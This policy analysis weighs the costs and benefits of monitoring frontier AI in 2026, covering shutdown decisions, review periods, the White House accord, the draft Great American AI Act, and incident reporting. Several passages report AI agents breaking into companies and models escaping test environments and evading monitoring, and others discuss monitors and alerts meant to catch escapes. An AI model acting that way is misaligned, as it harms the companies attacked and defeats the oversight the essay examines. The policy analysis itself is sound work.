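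Officials could also spend three days checking each warning before they act. Suppose the check identifies four of the five dangerous models but wrongly confirms 10 of the 95 false alarms, and each of those four models does $1 billion in damage during the check. The total is then $38 billion: $14 billion for 14 shutdowns, $20 billion for the missed model and $4 billion for the delay. The last column shows the totals if a dangerous model would cause $200 billion in damage.

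| Policy | Shutdowns | Dangerous models missed | Total cost at $20 billion each | Total cost at $200 billion each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every warning | 0 | 5 | $100 billion | $1,000 billion |
| Shut down after every warning | 100 | 0 | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Check for three days first | 14 | 1 | $38 billion | $218 billion |

Checking a warning before shutting down a model leads to by far the smallest total losses when the possible damage is moderate. But if the damage could be very large, missing one dangerous model would do more harm than all the false alarms together, so officials should shut down first. They should therefore require less proof before acting on a warning about a pandemic pathogen than on one about ordinary hacking.

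The example leaves out some harms of false alarms. After several, companies may report fewer problems, and officials may stop believing their own testers. Rasser adds that each unpredictable shutdown gives foreign customers a reason to switch to Chinese models, which the US government cannot recall.

Better testing improves the choice. If the three-day check recognised all five dangerous models but still wrongly confirmed 10 others as dangerous, the 15 shutdowns would cost $15 billion and the delay would cause $5 billion in damage, for a total of $20 billion in either column. In the severe case, catching that fifth model would save $198 billion. The Institute for Progress estimates that a properly equipped CAISI would cost about $84 million a year.

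## Does monitoring slow adoption, and does fast adoption outrun monitoring?

A mistaken shutdown is the most obvious way for monitoring to slow the use of AI, but shutdowns are rare. Critics of heavier monitoring worry more that routine monitoring delays useful products, burdens small firms with paperwork, and lets foreign rivals catch up. Supporters answer that businesses adopt AI faster when they trust it, that well-informed officials write narrower rules, and that monitoring can prevent disasters that would lead to bans. Evidence supports some of these claims, but much of it comes from other industries.

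How much monitoring slows adoption depends on the kind of monitoring. A review before release can delay a product for weeks, but an incident report causes no delay because the incident has already happened.

### What reviews and paperwork cost

Some of the best evidence on delay comes from a 2017 study by Ariel Dora Stern of Harvard Business School, which measured how long US regulators took to approve high-risk medical devices. The first company with a new kind of device waited about 34%, or 7.2 months, longer than the next company with a similar one. Small companies were also less likely to go first. But the delay had little to do with how novel the technology was, and approvals became quicker once the regulator had published objective guidelines. If AI reviews work the same way, developers lose time mainly because they don't know what officials want. The American framework for frontier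 models is unpublished, so it may cause delays that a public one would avoid.

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that a high-risk AI system costing about €170,000 would need another €6,000 to €7,000 of work to comply and €3,000 to €7,500 of checks, which together add 5% to 9% to the cost. A company without a formal quality management system would also have to set one up, which would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year, according to the study behind the estimate. A setup cost of €193,000 is 19% of a year's revenue for a firm that earns €1 million and 0.02% for one that earns €1 billion.

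These were forecasts about products such as software that screens job applicants. Laws on frontier models affect far fewer companies, most of them very large.

The economist Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. They found that Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, drove out about a third of the available apps, and that the number of new ones fell by half. This is good evidence that regulation can push out small suppliers, but weaker evidence about monitoring, because the privacy law restricts what companies may do with personal data, whereas a reporting duty only requires them to tell someone what happened.

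Surveys of businesses suggest that regulation is not the main obstacle to AI adoption. When the US Census Bureau asked businesses why they did not use AI, the most common answer was that it did not apply to their work. The Bank of England's 2024 survey of financial firms found that the largest regulatory constraint was data protection, and the largest non-regulatory constraint was the safety, security and robustness of the models. Some firms may therefore be waiting for safer AI as well as lighter rules.

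### Would longer reviews help China catch up?

President Trump defended his light approach to AI regulation in September 2026, after AI agents had broken into several companies. Johnson (2026) reports in *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* that Trump and his officials consistently gave fear of Chinese dominance as a reason.

A longer government review could use up most of an American model's public lead. On Raschka's measure of overall ability, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 64 days after Fable's release. If a longer review had delayed Fable by another 60 days, its public lead would have been four days.

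That calculation assumes that Moonshot would have finished on the same date even if Fable's release had been delayed. If Moonshot learned something from the release, a delay might have slowed Moonshot too. At least at first, a delay would mostly mean lost sales for Fable's developer, since the NSA would have the model throughout the review.

Chinese companies have come within months of the frontier even though many of their chatbots must pass security assessments, which complicates the argument that reviews make a country lose ground. They might have come closer without the assessments, so this doesn't prove that reviews are harmless. The fear of losing ground is reasonable for a review of three months or more, but mostly unsupported for one of a few weeks.

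### Does monitoring help adoption?

CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) calls effective risk management "not a brake on progress but a prerequisite for it", partly because it sustains public trust. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made much the same argument at the White House in September, but neither offered figures to support it.

Survey evidence is mixed. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a 2025 report. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, and 70% thought regulation was necessary, but about two thirds used AI regularly. Many people evidently use AI without trusting it much. Trust may matter more to a hospital choosing software for its emergency department than to someone who wants help with an email.

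Monitoring can build trust only if people see the results. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) finds no public record of how agencies use CAISI's evaluations in purchasing or in decisions about critical infrastructure, and CAISI no longer publishes the evaluations.

The second argument, that informed officials write narrower rules, is plausible. With better test results in June, officials might have asked Anthropic for a new classifier before cutting off access to Fable 5. But more information can also lead to broader rules. California began moving towards mandatory safety standards after the summer's break-ins showed how little its reporting law covered.

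CNAS's third argument is that a catastrophe could set AI back for decades, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did to nuclear power. The American example is less clear, because utilities had already cancelled dozens of planned reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. The European examples are better. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and Italy had closed its reactors by 1990. Germany shut eight reactors within months of the Fukushima accident in 2011 and the last three in 2023.

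Monitoring might have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water. They recovered in time. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake when the same kind of valve stuck open, and nobody had warned them about Davis-Besse.

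AI has not yet had an accident that tests the comparison. The break-ins of 2026 killed nobody, and Washington responded with a voluntary agreement.

### From 90 days to 30

The Trump administration had to choose between speed and scrutiny when it wrote Executive Order 14409. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), an earlier outline asked developers for 90 days of access before a model's public release. The White House postponed the May signing of an earlier version after companies complained of overregulation. The order Trump signed on June 2 asks for up to 30 days and rules out mandatory licences. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) interprets the order as an attempt to see what advanced models can do without creating a formal approval process.

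METR estimates that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about 1.2-fold in 30 days and 1.8-fold in 90. A company that waited 90 days would be selling a model well behind the one in its own laboratory, which is what the companies wanted to avoid.

The government gave up 60 days that testers could have used. The remaining 30 days look short for finding and repairing unknown problems, since Anthropic and the government needed 18 days in June to deal with a single known jailbreak. But others need time too. The 60 days are nearly as long as the nine weeks in which Project Glasswing's participants had Mythos Preview before Anthropic released a similar model to the public. An extra month would probably do more for security if software makers and hospitals had the model during it than if only the NSA did.

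### Small laboratories and the "government-approved" label

Even a voluntary review can distort competition. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that the framework apparently covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the White House's August briefing, which only a handful of companies attended, told her that officials had not clearly defined either condition.

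Open-weight models seem to be outside the framework, which could help or hurt their developers. These developers avoid the delay of a review, but customers might prefer a closed model that looks "government-approved", and a developer that wanted a review to reassure them might not be able to get one. Officials could reduce this problem by stating publicly that a review is not a mark of quality, or by letting any developer with a sufficiently capable model apply.

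The exclusion also covers open-weight models, which spread most easily. Chinese developers would be unlikely to volunteer for review, but Amazon and other American companies publish weights too. A review before publication is the last chance to find a danger while someone can still withhold the model.

The framework may also slow large developers' work. AI companies use unreleased models to write code and do research, but during the review, a submitted model would stay in a high-security environment, and the company's employees would have limited access to it. The same restrictions would reduce the risk from internal use, which played a part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

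Critics who disagree about regulation have objected to how officials made these choices. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, told Nolan's readers to expect an approach more "arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers called the strategy "ad-hoc".

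### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, and making sure that models do not hack other systems in unintended ways.
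2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord creates no legal duties, but it mentions that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's Dario Amodei considered it only "a start", while David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Vice President Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

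The outside audit is the most valuable promise, because a company may overlook its own mistakes or prefer to ignore them. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. So even if an internal team like the one in the second layer finds a problem, the company may not fix it.

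But the findings from all four layers go to the company's board, and no layer requires a report to the government. The accord may make companies safer while giving officials very little information about whether it has.

### Who gets to make the rules?

Companies that operate across the United States would rather follow one set of AI rules than fifty. Congress has repeatedly considered overriding state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Republican lawmakers tried again to override state laws that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

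The White House then acted without Congress. Executive Order 14365, from December 2025, set up a process for identifying state laws to challenge and tied that process to federal grants. In January the Justice Department created a task force to challenge such laws in court. Since the order, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has fought each federal attempt to override state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's view that only Congress could override the states.

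In March the White House (2026) asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard for AI. States would keep general laws, such as those on fraud and child protection, but could not regulate AI development. Congress would not create a new rulemaking body for AI, but it would ensure that security agencies understood frontier models, partly by consulting developers. On its own, this plan could replace state incident reporting for frontier models with voluntary consultations with developers.

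Europe has relaxed its rules more selectively. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. It did so partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The EU has since postponed those requirements but left the rules for general-purpose models in force, so the delay mainly affects the makers of ordinary products. The Commission also proposed a single portal through which a company could report one cyber incident under several EU laws, which would save paperwork without reducing what officials learn.

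### The trade-off in the draft Great American AI Act

The draft by Obernolte and Trahan would override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development and impose federal duties instead. States could still regulate how people use AI. The federal duties would apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and would depend on the company's revenue.

| Annual revenue | Report incidents within 15 days | Publish a report with each new model | Publish a risk framework | Independent audit every six months |
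|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $50 million | No | No | No | No |
| $50 million to $500 million | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Over $500 million | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

This spares small firms most of the cost, but revenue is an imperfect measure of danger. A start-up that had raised billions of dollars could train a very capable model before selling anything, and it would not have to file any reports.

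The draft's definition of an incident is broader than California's. It includes any loss of control of a frontier model and any failure of its safeguards, even if nobody is hurt. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably have qualified.

The draft also writes the trade-off between benefit and risk into law. Auditors would have to judge whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which means that the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. Roughly, if *B* is the expected benefit, *p* the probability of a catastrophe and *C* its cost, the risk is acceptable when:

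*B* > *p* × *C*

If a model's expected benefits were $50 billion, a 4% chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe would be acceptable, because the expected loss would be only $40 billion. Many people would reject that risk, especially if the benefits went mainly to the company and its customers. Nobody can estimate the probability of catastrophe with much confidence, so two honest auditors could reach opposite conclusions.

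Timing is another weakness. The override seems to take effect as soon as the act becomes law, but the testing centre would have 180 days to set up its reporting channel, and developers might have no working system to report to until it does. Companies would have a year before their first audit. The override, the reports and the audits would all expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

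Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July, lawmakers introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act, which proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Trahan, a co-sponsor, wants a civilian agency to run the system so that the public can question it.

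Support for federal rules now comes from several sources. Republican senator Todd Young warned that AI-enabled attacks could hit hospitals and electric grids (Gold, 2026, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*). Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, wants the new Congress to set safety standards when Democrats take the majority in January (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

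### Should companies have to share information?

Voluntary sharing needs no new law and can cover dangers that no legislator foresaw. A researcher can mention a vague worry to a government tester before lawyers have decided whether it meets a definition. The draft act would encourage such sharing by barring governments from using information a company gave the testing centre as a basis for regulating it. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) notes that the act would also extend the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information through fiscal 2035.

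However, companies have the least reason to volunteer the most damaging facts. If nine developers with nothing serious to report share everything and a tenth hides a dangerous failure, officials might conclude from the nine clean records that the industry is safe. CNAS expects voluntary commitments to become less reliable as companies have more to lose from transparency, and it wants the government to prepare a plan for compulsory sharing and testing in case those commitments fail.

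Outside evaluators can't fully solve this problem while developers control their access. Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, reports testimony to Congress by METR's president, Chris Painter, that METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI invited it. Nondisclosure agreements limit what evaluators may say publicly, though evaluators can publish some findings, such as those about potentially catastrophic risks.

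Johnson's article mainly covers a letter that Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell and Republican Senator Mike Rounds sent to Jay Clayton and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios on October 13. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, the senators say that companies and researchers are examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments, evaded monitoring or did other unexpected things. They want CAISSI to lead work on measurable safety standards that also cover the environments where companies test models and use them internally. They also want federal laboratories, universities and qualified private evaluators to test models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and escapes.

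These proposals would give the government more testers and make it less dependent on the evaluators that companies choose. But a developer could still refuse to give those testers an unreleased model, and the officials who received the letter probably can't change that without a new law.

Requiring companies to report makes most sense for facts that are easy to report and tempting to hide, such as a break-in at another company. It works less well for early suspicions, which engineers may stop writing down if every note could become evidence. A sensible law could require companies to report a short list of events promptly and protect anything else they choose to share.

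### Why monitoring falls behind

Tests of AI models go out of date quickly. If the hardest task in a test takes a skilled person *H* hours, the best models can already complete tasks of *h* hours, and that length doubles every *d* months, the test will last about:

*d* × log₂(*H*/*h*) months

With METR's figures for November 2026, *h* is 27 hours and *d* is 3.6 months. A test whose hardest task takes 100 hours would last less than seven months. To last two years, a test would need a task of about 2,700 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. Testers could hardly pay several experts to work that long on one task just to measure its difficulty.

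Surveys miss new kinds of use. The Census Bureau did not ask about AI in all business functions until three years after ChatGPT came out. A bank's survey answers also don't cover how other people's AI affects the bank. In a second letter to Clayton, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published in November, Cantwell and Rounds describe unauthorised AI agents getting into customers' accounts at major American banks. In some cases the banks can't tell whether the customer sent the agent.

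Government hiring is even slower. The U.S. Tech Force, a federal recruitment programme that started in December 2025, had hired only 10 people by late May, according to Defense One. An average federal hire takes about 100 days, and at METR's rate, the length of task that models can complete nearly doubles in that time. The draft act would let the testing centre bypass ordinary hiring rules and pay specialists up to the vice president's salary, which is far less than leading laboratories pay senior researchers.

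Painter told Congress that companies now rely largely on AI to monitor AI agents, because the agents are too numerous and too fast for people to supervise. A government that wants to read the agents' records will probably also have to use AI, which could share the weaknesses of the models it monitors.

### Triggers and automatic reports

One remedy is to decide in advance how to respond to particular events, as some developers do in their if-then commitments. The draft act contains several such rules. An auditor who learns that a model's new abilities have invalidated an earlier finding must tell the testing centre within seven days. The centre can order an extra audit after an incident. It must withdraw an auditor's licence if new technology has made the auditor's methods obsolete, which gives auditors a strong reason to update their tests.

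Governments could also set triggers based on the spread of a capability. For example, CISA could promise emergency help with patching as soon as any open-weight model completed a particular simulated attack. UK AISI's December test of Kimi K3.1 Pro might have triggered that help. Companies would benefit too, because they would know in advance which results would lead to restrictions.

However, politicians can change triggers. Before Trump signed his order, the period in it was shortened from 90 days to 30, and the EU moved its dates for high-risk AI when the standards were late.

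Automatic reporting would save more time after an incident, since most of the delay in the 2026 break-ins came before the companies noticed anything. A test environment could alert the company, and perhaps CAISSI, whenever an agent connected to an outside address. Hosts could also automatically send their totals of AI use by industry. Once a company had built such a system, each extra report would cost almost nothing.

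The number of alerts could overwhelm the people who receive them. If 30,000 alerts reached CAISSI's roughly 30 employees, each would have about 1,000 to read. At 15 minutes an alert, that would take the whole office more than six weeks. Software would have to sort the alerts first, and companies would have to filter out harmless ones, such as routine software updates, without removing the first sign of an escape.

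### Spending on resilience

A government can also prepare for attacks without knowing which model will make them possible. Hospitals can keep offline backups and practise working without their computers. Software makers can rewrite vulnerable code, and public health agencies can stockpile protective equipment. These measures work whether attackers use a closed model, an open-weight model or no AI at all, and they don't delay anybody's product.

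In their November letter, Cantwell and Rounds ask Clayton's task force to start a national cyber defence challenge in which participants would use AI to find and fix flaws in widely used software. NIST would develop independent ways to measure how quickly and reliably they fixed flaws. The senators want banks, hospitals, utilities and small businesses to have the tools. They also want security standards for defensive AI agents, which can introduce dangerous code or exceed their instructions.

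This approach would speed up one kind of AI adoption, so it appeals to people on both sides of the argument about regulation. But it is expensive, and it works better for computers than for biology, because nobody can protect a population against a new pathogen in a week. Officials would still need monitoring to decide what to protect first.

Resilience reduces how much warning a country needs. If open-weight models are six months behind the frontier, a utility that needs twelve months to replace vulnerable control software has to start work based on a forecast. If it could do the work in five months, it could wait until a test showed that a frontier model could exploit the software and still finish a month before anyone could download a model with the same ability.
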